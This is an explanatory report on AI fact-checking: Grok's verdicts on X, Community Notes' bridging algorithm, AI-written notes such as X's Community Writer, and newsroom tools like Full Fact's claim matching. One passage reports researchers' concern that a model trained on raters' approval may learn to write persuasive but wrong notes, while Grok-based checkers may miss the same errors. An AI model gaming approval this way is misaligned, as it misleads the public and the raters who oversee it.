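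Among posts that received a definite verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. This figure relies on Grok being right, but it changes little when the data are limited to sincere questions (53.2%) or adjusted using Perplexity's judgments (50.2%). The share also varied little by subject, from 49.4% for posts about religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate.

Professional fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of those from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". The organisations choose what to check and concentrate on suspicious claims, whereas Grok checks whatever users send. Wisconsin Watch, an outlet that lets readers choose, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked true.

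People who doubt a post are therefore wrong about half the time, so much of a public verifier's job is confirming accurate posts. Labelling true claims false is a serious fault in that job. On X, a model that labelled about 70% of true claims false, as two commercial models in the previous section did, would wrongly discredit about a third of the posts that people ask about.

### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

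Community Notes could catch Grok's mistakes, but it covers few of the posts that users ask Grok about. Of the 29,294 queried posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 15.6% had at least one proposed note and only 3.3% had a publicly visible one. Weighting the posts by likes, a rough measure of reach, raises the share with a visible note to only 5.3%.

Notes also arrive late. Only 5.7% of the posts with a visible note had one before the first question to Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. Grok responds in a minute, but someone has to ask first. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median request came about six hours after the post, when many of its readers had probably moved on.

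The bots and the notes sometimes disagree. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites an early version of Renault and colleagues' paper, in which the bots judged 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had labelled misleading to be true. Some of these disagreements may involve no error by either side, since a post can be accurate and still mislead. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify 171 visible notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and no human checked the results. According to the model's classification, 57.3% of the notes called the central claim false, while 37.4% did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, a detail, missing context or outdated information.

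Community Notes can't do much when Grok wrongly rejects an accurate post, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors can write a note that classifies a post as "not misleading", and other users can rate it, but it can't earn the "Helpful" status it needs to appear in public. X stopped giving such notes any status in March 2022, after observing that raters often said the posts didn't need a note. It restored some statuses later that year, but not "Helpful". Wack and Warren found the exclusion still in the programme's public code in August 2026. X's documentation says the company plans to lift it but gives no date.

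Contributors still wrote 2,981 of these notes on the queried posts, 27.3% of all notes there. Raters marked them "Helpful" more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but none appeared under the posts. The comparison uses raw ratings, not the score that X computes from them, so some of the notes would probably have failed X's test even without the rule. A reader who sees Grok call a true post false will therefore find no note under the post to contradict Grok. A note on Grok's own reply could do so instead, but visible notes on replies are extremely rare. Wack and Warren found one among the 5,384 queried posts that were replies.

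Grok may also have weakened Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection over the next three months. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes but did not claim that Grok had caused it. The effect of some other change on X could easily look like an effect of Grok in a projection based on three months of data.

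Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a helpful note. This isn't strong evidence against Zhou and Hou, because the study compares posts with each other and would miss a general decline in people's willingness to write notes. According to Wack and Warren's figures, the number of notes fell from about 1.05 million in 2024 to 810,000 in 2025. It rose to 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026, but that total includes notes written by AI.

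### Whether people believe the verdicts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,159 people to see political headlines with or without fact-checks from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

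The model's mistakes help to explain this. DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed a true headline less when the model wrongly labelled it false, and believed a false headline more when the model gave an unsure verdict. The second result casts doubt on abstention as the safe choice when evidence is thin. Some people may have taken "I'm not sure" to mean that the headline had passed a check.

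GPT-3.5 is an old model, and later experiments have been more favourable. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues report a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

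Telling participants which model wrote a fact-check led Republicans and Democrats to respond differently when the model was Grok, but not when it was Perplexity. Someone who tags Grok on X knows which model is answering, so the version of the experiment that named the model is closer to real use.

Knowing that AI was involved seems to matter less. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks remained persuasive when participants learned that AI had written them or had retrieved them from human fact-checkers.

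Evidence is mixed on how people's politics affect their response to AI fact-checks. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports that in experiments in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to AI and human fact-checkers. A post on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) reports that AI fact-checks may be especially good at reducing Republicans' engagement with false posts by other Republicans. The two findings could both be true, since someone may stop sharing a claim but still believe it.

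He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested political slant more directly. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, restricted one to left-leaning news sites and the other to right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. Their 705 American participants rated how much they trusted a set of political headlines, then had to question a chatbot about each headline before rating it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

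Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's perceived slant made no difference for false headlines, but a politically distant chatbot raised trust somewhat less for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. Together with Renault and colleagues' result, this suggests that people may react more to Grok's reputation than to political slant itself. Participants in He and colleagues' experiments saw lists of news outlets, not a famous brand they might already like or dislike.

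The chatbots also changed people's trust when they were wrong or inconclusive. This agrees with the 2024 result, so the problem persisted despite a much stronger model and live web search. A better model may make the remaining errors harder to spot, because they come with the same fluent reasons and links as its correct answers.

The size of the effect on X is less certain. Participants rated the same headlines before and after using the chatbot, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to. Participants also had to read the answers, while people on X can ignore Grok or argue with it. Wack and Warren could see what Grok told people in tens of thousands of threads, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

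## AI-written Community Notes on X

Grok's replies on X appear without anyone reviewing them first, but the public sees a Community Note only after other users rate it helpful, whether a person or an AI wrote it. X's Community Notes team therefore argues that people remain in charge, even though AI now writes more than half of the notes on display. How much control people have depends on how X uses ratings to decide which notes to show, and on how well volunteers can check the notes they rate.

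### How the bridging algorithm chooses notes

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which X records as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply displayed the notes with the highest averages, whichever political side had more raters could push its own notes through. X designed the bridging algorithm to prevent this. The algorithm predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

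The overall mean reflects how readily people mark notes helpful in general, and the rater intercept shows how generous one rater is compared with others. The two factors represent viewpoint. X infers each rater's factor from past ratings rather than asking about their politics. Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that, in practice, negative values go with left-leaning ratings and positive values with right-leaning ones. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint can't explain. The algorithm fits all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings.

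An invented example has two notes, an overall mean of 0.3, and two raters who each have an intercept of 0.1. One rater leans right (factor 0.8) and the other leans left (factor −0.8).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note factor | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Predicted rating, right-leaning rater | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predicted rating, left-leaning rater | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The right-leaning rater would probably mark both notes helpful, but the left-leaning rater would almost certainly reject note B. If nine in ten raters leaned right, note B's average rating would be about 0.88, and a majority vote would display it. The bridging algorithm would not display it, because its intercept is only 0.1.

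According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the main model still requires a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and to pass some further checks, to be displayed. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which has a threshold of 0.51 and can display notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. X recalculates the scores every hour and normally fixes a note's status after two weeks.

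The number of ratings matters too, because the algorithm pulls every intercept towards zero. This stops a handful of friendly raters from getting a note displayed. Laprevotte calculates that the pull has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero. Suppose equal numbers of raters from the two sides all mark note A helpful. The overall mean and the rater's generosity explain, on average, 0.4 of each rating of 1, leaving 0.6 unexplained. After ten ratings the intercept would be only about 0.32. After 20 it would reach 0.41, and the note could be displayed.

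### How an AI account earns the right to write notes

X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how the system works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

To set up an AI note writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The AI first submits practice notes, and X tests the latest 50. At least 95% must contain links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A small model called ClaimOpinion then estimates whether raters would say each note addresses the claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that earned Helpful status, and no more than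 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A link passes if the page loads, even if the page contradicts the note. When Miller and colleagues wrote, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 had published a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

After admission, an AI writer has a daily limit that depends on its *hit rate*. X counts the writer's notes with Helpful status, subtracts those that raters judged not helpful, and divides by the total, which usually excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If 14 of 100 notes were helpful, 4 were not helpful and 82 were undecided, the hit rate would be 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500, the maximum. Human writers have no such limit. Their average hit rate is 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day.

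X also supplies the posts that AI writers work on. It sorts them into four feeds according to how many users have requested a note or signalled doubt in other ways, such as asking Grok whether the post is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day and the largest 24,389. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten, but a smaller share of them end up with a displayed note. X opens that feed only to writers with a good recent record.

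### The Community Writer

The largest AI note writer is the Community Writer, which X's Community Notes team runs. It uses the same interface, feeds and quotas as outside writers, and SpaceXAI has published its code.

The Community Writer first selects posts using a model that estimates how likely each one is to end up with a note on display, not how likely it is to be false. In June, the model kept only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed. This saved a lot of work, but the filtered feed included 55.8% of the posts on which human writers earned Helpful status, down from 73.4% in the full feed.

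Two versions of Grok then draft the notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions. CN Grok needs fewer instructions because X trained it further on data about the notes people had found helpful. Both can search the web and X, and both can decline to write a note if the post doesn't need one or the sources are inadequate. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.

Several more checks reject weak drafts. A customised version of Grok predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Another check looks for mistakes that recent failed notes also made. The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking the evidence, by comparing images of the post with images of the cited pages. For example, if a note says that a photograph is old, the source must show exactly the same photograph.

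The last stage is *deleting*. Once a note has three ratings, the Community Writer reviews them every minute and withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed.

Over 28 days in June, 682,889 posts passed through the largest feed. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and X displayed one of its notes on 946 of those posts. Human raters decided which submitted notes appeared, but software had already discarded about 88% of the drafts. Both writing models and at least one of the rejectors are versions of Grok, so a check may miss an error for the same reason that the writer made it. Outsiders may also struggle to build an equivalent of CN Grok, because X forbids developers to train large general-purpose models on its content.

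### How concentrated the writing has become

AI went from a minor contributor to the main source of visible notes in about six months. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found eight official AI accounts in early November 2025 (*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, CJR, 2025). Later that month, Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) that one of them, under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, had written 1,143 notes since September, more than twice as many as any human. About 174 of its notes had earned Helpful status.

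Later counts differ in what they cover. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) analysed seven months of X's public data for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style content rules. A public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, also includes *collaborative notes*, which Grok drafts and users help revise.

| Period | Share of notes on display | Whose notes the figure counts |
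|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 (CJR) | 5–10% a day | Eight AI accounts |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (Purnell) | 13.9% | 24 AI accounts |
| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | 50.3% | Eight AI contributors |
| Mid-May 2026, seven-day average (*Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*) | 53.6% | All AI accounts, plus collaborative notes |
| 2–29 June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | 52% | The Community Writer alone, without collaborative notes |

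The eight leading accounts may have fewer than eight independent operators. The Community Writer uses several accounts, some of them for experiments, and Li and Bakker also ran more than one. In May, Indicator described the bots' operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but the June figure makes it likely that several of the eight accounts belonged to X itself. Outsiders can check this in X's published code, which lists the accounts its team has used.

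The June figure matters most for the risk of a single point of failure, because one team now runs the programme, maintains the scoring algorithm and operates the writer behind most visible notes. The Community Writer's share of views was slightly higher, at 55%, partly because its notes tend to arrive early. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

### How raters judge AI notes

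In Purnell's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Differences in the rules for AI and human writers explain part of the gap. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.9%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already questioned, whereas people can write about any post.

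Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by looking at AI and human notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer, which used a Grok model for research and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for writing. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the AI notes often had less time to collect ratings. X gave AI writers access to posts only after enough users had flagged them, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. A shortage of ratings alone can keep a note off display, as the example of note A shows.

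Individual ratings avoid much of this problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes 0.098 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters scored them 0.095 higher. Among right-leaning raters the difference was only 0.012, so by this estimate the advantage almost disappears on the right, although Li and Bakker describe it as holding across the political spectrum.

They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had a mean intercept of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many AI and human notes would have been shown was too small to rule out chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time.

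These results suggest that raters like a well-built AI writer's notes at least as much as human ones. However, X tells raters which notes come from AI, and some may have reacted to the label. The AI writer tested also wasn't the Community Writer, although Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer's notes had a higher success rate than those of other AI writers.

In both studies, raters who found fault with a note were more likely to say it wasn't needed if an AI had written it. In Purnell's data, this was the most common complaint about AI notes, given in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke.

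### Why helpful notes may not be accurate

A rating records whether someone found a note helpful, and people can be wrong about that. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of 1,200 notes on health, concluded that raters often confuse fluent writing with factual accuracy. This is a particular concern with AI notes, which are nearly always fluent.

Suppose an AI note under the Eastmere library post said that the council had cut the budget by 25%, and linked to the January newspaper article. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters could both open the link, find the figure and mark the note helpful. The bridging algorithm is good at stopping notes that only one side accepts, but it would do little to stop this error because raters on both sides had accepted it.

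Raters can give reasons for their ratings, which provide some indirect evidence of accuracy. Purnell found that raters gave "incorrect" as a reason in 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. In Li and Bakker's test, the shares were 24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters therefore don't seem to judge AI notes incorrect more often than human notes. But these ratings don't capture errors that raters missed.

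The direct evidence on accuracy predates AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined, all about COVID-19 vaccines, were entirely accurate. They did not have experts check whether the AI notes on display were true, and neither did Purnell or Li and Bakker. This is a serious gap, but it wouldn't be hard to fill. X publishes the notes and their sources, so fact-checkers could judge a random sample without knowing who wrote each note.

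Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. The Community Writer had notes showing on roughly 3,600 posts in the four weeks of June. If 97% of those notes were entirely accurate, about 110 posts would still have carried a note with some error. The true number could be much lower or higher, since nobody has measured it and vaccines are an unusually well-documented subject.

### What human raters can catch

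X responds to worries about AI notes by saying that people decide which ones to show. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president responsible for the programme, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and pointed to the growing number on display. But counting the notes that pass X's test can't show how well the test works.

Raters do stop some bad notes. CJR found an AI draft that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and raters kept it off display. They also never approved an incorrect draft about a Boston protest video, although screenshots of it spread anyway. Most people would spot the error about Trump without research, but an outdated budget figure from a respectable newspaper is much harder to catch.

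Li, De and colleagues (2025), including Coleman and other members of X's Community Notes team, foresaw this problem in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, before X allowed AI writers. They supported AI writers as long as only humans rated the notes, but warned that a model trained to earn high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that were wrong. They also warned that as models improved, they could more easily assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

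They nevertheless proposed training models on raters' feedback. One model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, a program would calculate the note intercept from those predictions, and the writing model would learn to produce notes with higher predicted intercepts. Miller and colleagues trained CN Grok on what people had found helpful, but they don't say whether they used exactly this method. The Community Writer also uses predicted helpfulness to choose posts and reject drafts. Apart from the Screenshot Rejector and the instructions to use good sources, most of the system is designed to win raters' approval.

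Training a model on raters' approval isn't necessarily harmful, since raters often reward good sources and neutral language, which probably go with accuracy. The danger arises when raters prefer a less accurate note, because training pushes the model towards what they approve of. Li and colleagues suggested giving raters two AI assistants, one to attack a note's claims and one to defend them. This could help, though an assistant built on the model that wrote the note might miss the same errors.

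They also warned that AI could produce more notes than volunteers could rate. The programme already had a backlog, and AI accounts can't rate notes. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten to be displayed, while about five are enough for it to fail.

So far the Community Writer has needed relatively little of raters' time. In June its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes displayed. Purnell found a similar pattern for AI writers in general, with 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. Much of the saving comes from fewer ratings going to notes that fail. This benefits volunteers, but it doesn't show that anyone examines the successful notes more closely.

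Li and colleagues also worried that AI notes would converge on one bland, inoffensive style. If one company's models write most visible notes, those models may also choose posts and sources in similar ways. Human writers can compensate for this only if they keep writing notes.

### Notes that Grok and users write together

X introduced collaborative notes in February 2026, partly to give people a larger role. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system then decides whether to publish a revised version.

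De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of AI-written notes up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts. Later versions usually scored higher than the first draft. The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. That seems sensible, although it leaves the AI to decide which human objections to act on. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing independently verifiable, and 4.8% objected to using AI at all.

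Few collaborative notes reach the public. Only 1.8% earned Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Some of this gap may come from counting every revised version as a separate note, but a shortage of raters also contributed. Even after De and colleagues combined all versions of each collaborative note, the median one had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

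Participants were mostly experienced contributors with stronger political leanings than other raters. They may be more skilled, but they are less representative of the public. Still, 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note, so the feature reaches posts that other contributors overlook.

### Getting more notes past the raters

Laprevotte has proposed a way to make better use of existing ratings. Many notes that raters like remain hidden because they never collect enough ratings. Among undecided notes that passed every main test except the intercept threshold, 33.7% would eventually reach it if future ratings resembled those they already had. Many will never receive enough further ratings, because raters tend to lose interest in a note within days.

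His rule would display a note if its ratings were stronger than those of at least five notes, on any subject, that X had already displayed. The comparison covers eight measures, including how much support and opposition came from each political side. The rule also blocks a note if one that raters had rejected had equally strong or stronger support, and it tests whether one more hostile rating would change the result.

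X doesn't use this system. Laprevotte tested it on 857,256 past notes, from November 2025 to August 2026. Used alongside X's algorithm, it would have displayed 39.2% more notes. To judge their quality, he used ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. The added notes' ratings were 85.8% favourable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X displayed.

The proposal would make it harder for hostile raters to suppress a good note but easier for a group to promote a bad one. In simulated attacks, five established accounts could get 17.7% of their target notes displayed, up from 4.0%. Because the rule relies on the same kind of ratings, it would not help catch errors that raters tend to miss.

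### Whether human writers are leaving

Fact-checkers generally want people to stay involved. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers and found that they saw AI note writers as complementing professional work rather than replacing it.

The number of people writing notes was already falling before AI arrived. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford found that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, according to Indicator, and that this number mostly declined in 2025. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

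The same researchers compared newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note fell just short. Having the note displayed made people 5% more likely to write another. The effect is small, but it is a reason to worry about AI writers, which compete with newcomers for raters' attention.

The evidence since then is mixed. Purnell found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, which suggests that AI notes were adding to human ones. But AI was writing fewer than 13% of all proposed notes at that point.

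Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes earning Helpful status rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of these notes in September 2026, all other writers combined were producing about 11% fewer than before AI arrived. This estimate is rough because it combines a June share with a September total, but it suggests that AI has replaced some human notes while greatly increasing the overall number.

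Human and AI writers also cover different posts. Among posts with a note on display in June, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true in many cases, but in others nobody else may have looked into the claim. If the Community Writer stopped working, volunteers would probably write notes on some of those posts, but fewer volunteers may remain the longer they leave the work to AI.

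## AI in newsrooms and fact-checking organisations

Professional fact-checkers use AI mostly for work that comes before a verdict, such as transcribing speeches and finding claims, so an AI error usually wastes a journalist's time or leaves a claim unchecked. The risk to the public is greater when software copies a journalist's verdict onto posts that nobody has reviewed, as Meta's does.

### Finding claims worth checking

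Full Fact makes some of the most widely used fact-checking tools. They collect text from news sites, social media, podcasts, live television and parliamentary records, and split it into sentences. A language model then sorts the claims by type. "GDP has risen by 2%" is a claim about a quantity, while "the economy will grow next year" is a prediction, which the software discards because nobody can verify it yet. Full Fact reports that this sorting reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

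The software also ranks claims, because there are still far too many for a small team to read. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that newer models estimate the harm a claim could do from how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. During live debates, the tools transcribe speech as it happens and alert fact-checkers when a politician repeats a claim they have already checked.

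A claim that fact-checking software ranks too low may never reach a human fact-checker. If many organisations use the same software, they could all overlook the same claim.

In 2024, 45 organisations in 26 countries used the tools, according to Full Fact (2024). In 2025 the number fell to 29 organisations in 14 countries, according to its *Annual Review 2025* (2026). Google gave the charity more than £1 million in 2024, directly or through related funds, and then withdrew its support.

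The Arab Fact-Checking Network, whose members had tried an Arabic version, lost access as a result. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey of 15 of the more than 25 organisations that took part. Thirteen said the tools had made their work significantly faster. Twelve could now check speeches live, including seven that had never been able to before. The number that could finish their daily monitoring in under an hour rose from one to eight.

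Full Fact ran the survey and sells licences for the tools, so it had an interest in good results. Still, the changes are large. Five of the organisations had made the software their main monitoring tool. When it disappeared, their backup was the slow manual work they had done before.

### Checking drafts before publication

Some newsrooms use AI to check their own articles. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* developed a tool that extracts factual statements from a draft, compares them with information from a model and from web pages, and gives each a confidence score. Fact-checkers investigate the statements with low scores, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. This should save time, but an error that the tool scores highly may get less attention than it would have without the tool.

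Shomrim, an Israeli investigative outlet, built a trial system that looks for more than 30 kinds of rhetorical and structural weakness in an article, according to JournalismAI's *Shomrim’s AI tool flags subtle news distortions*. The German technology site heise online runs an AI fact-checking process inside its publishing software, according to GXpress' *AI ‘translates team’s unique way of working into software’* (2026), but the article gives no results.

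*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) provides better evidence on how journalists experience AI tools in general. It draws on interviews about Norway's 2025 parliamentary election with AI managers and journalists at Dagbladet, NRK, TV2 and VG. All four managers said that internal AI tools had made journalistic work more efficient, but the journalists only partly agreed. One interviewee, who admitted to being weak on economic policy, said AI could overlook things in that area. Such gaps in knowledge limit human review, because people are least able to catch an AI's mistakes in subjects they don't know well.

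The managers also became more cautious. In January, Dagbladet's AI manager saw the election as an important area for trying out generative AI. By October, he thought using it in an election campaign was problematic.

### How claim matching works

Fact-checkers see many of the same claims again and again. Like a search by meaning, claim matching starts by turning the checked claim and a new sentence into lists of numbers, called vectors. Software can then measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction, usually with a formula called cosine similarity:

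similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the top line is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. In practice, vectors have hundreds of numbers or more.

This method can mix up names such as Eastmere and Westmere, so a high score isn't enough to establish a match. Full Fact therefore added name recognition and trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a match. The software reports a match if that probability is above a chosen threshold. More recently, Full Fact added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages.

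Full Fact uses AI tools, but a person decides what to do with the results. In 2025 its fact-checkers investigated a claim that Britain had the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world, and used the tools to find who had repeated it. The Lancet, the BMJ and the House of Commons Library were among those that issued corrections. Before those corrections, a chatbot that searched only reputable sources could easily have confirmed the claim.

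Matching claims to earlier fact-checks doesn't help with a claim that nobody has checked. The Duke Reporters' Lab built a system called Squash that displayed earlier fact-checks on screen during live speeches. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) covers a conference where Bill Adair presented Squash and said that transcription errors limited it and that it sometimes had no earlier fact-check to display.

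### How one rating reaches many posts

Meta automatically copies a fact-checker's rating to identical or nearly identical posts. In the second half of 2025, it used more than 120,000 fact-checking articles to label over 17 million pieces of content on Facebook in the European Economic Area, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 140 per article, but the number probably varies widely, from one label for some articles to thousands for others.

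Facebook also restricts accounts that repeatedly share posts rated false or near-identical copies of them. Facebook can therefore penalise people for sharing posts no fact-checker has read, although Meta allows appeals.

Some countries also have few organisations that rate content. Meta's list of partners covers 26 EU countries, and eight have only one partner. AFP works in 17 of the 26 and is the sole partner in Cyprus, Finland and Hungary. Partners from other countries can rate the same content, which provides some backup, but they may not know the language or the local politics.

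Suppose a fact-checker relies on the outdated January article about Eastmere and rates the accurate post "False". Meta's software then finds 10,000 near-identical posts and labels them all. If each gets 200 views, people will see the wrong label 2 million times because of one mistake.

Copying ratings doesn't necessarily produce more errors on average. If fact-checkers get 5% of ratings wrong and could check all 10,000 posts independently, they would mislabel about 500. With copying, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 labels are wrong and a 95% chance that none are, which also averages 500. But copied labels all agree, whereas independent checks would produce about 9,500 correct labels that contradict the wrong ones and might prompt someone to look again. The advantage of copying is that changing one rating could correct the labels on all 10,000 posts, as long as the software also passes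 on corrections.

Software can also attach a correct rating to the wrong posts. In another invented example, a fact-checker has correctly rated a false claim about libraries. There are 10,000 real repeats of the claim and 1 million other posts about libraries, and the software has to tell them apart:

| Matching threshold | Repeats labelled | Repeats missed | Other posts labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
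|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 9,800 | 200 | 20,000 | 67% |

At the lowest threshold, the software labels only 2% of posts that don't repeat the hoax, but there are so many of these posts that most of its labels are wrong. Full Fact can tolerate quite a few false matches because a person can dismiss an alert. Meta's labels take effect automatically. Meta applies them only to near-identical content, which suggests a strict threshold, so reworded versions of a hoax may go unlabelled. A strict threshold doesn't help when the original rating is wrong, because exact copies of the post will still be labelled.

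### ClaimReview after Google's withdrawal

ClaimReview, the code behind Google's former fact-check display, stores the claim and the verdict in separate labelled fields. In an example from Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)*, an organisation rates a claim 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the label "False". Without such fields, a program has to work out the verdict from the article, and might misread a headline that repeats a false claim as endorsing it.

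Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* and a few others developed ClaimReview, a system for tagging fact-checks so that search engines can identify them, in 2015. Fact-checkers had used it to tag more than 250,000 articles by July 2025, according to Poynter. People in the EU saw fact-checks in Google's results over 120 million times in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact.

When Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying tagged fact-checks, it said the affected features were not commonly used and no longer added significant value for users. Google kept its database of these fact-checks, and ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) still drew on it in February 2026. Compiling the report took 75 searches because Google offers no complete list.

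Google could close this database as well. Adair has urged fact-checkers not to let technology companies alone maintain such a collection. Another organisation could rebuild the database by collecting the tags again, because they are on the fact-checkers' own pages and the format is open. This would take time and money, but being able to do it makes ClaimReview less fragile than tools that only one organisation can run.

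### When Grok relied on Factnameh

During the 2026 war in Iran, Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh, a small organisation that is the only Persian-language fact-checker to have signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, published an analysis of these citations in September 2026.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times the day before, 147 times on the day of the attack and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war.

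Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok passed that finding on to users who asked. This is a good example of an AI verifier bringing careful local fact-checking to people who would not have found it themselves.

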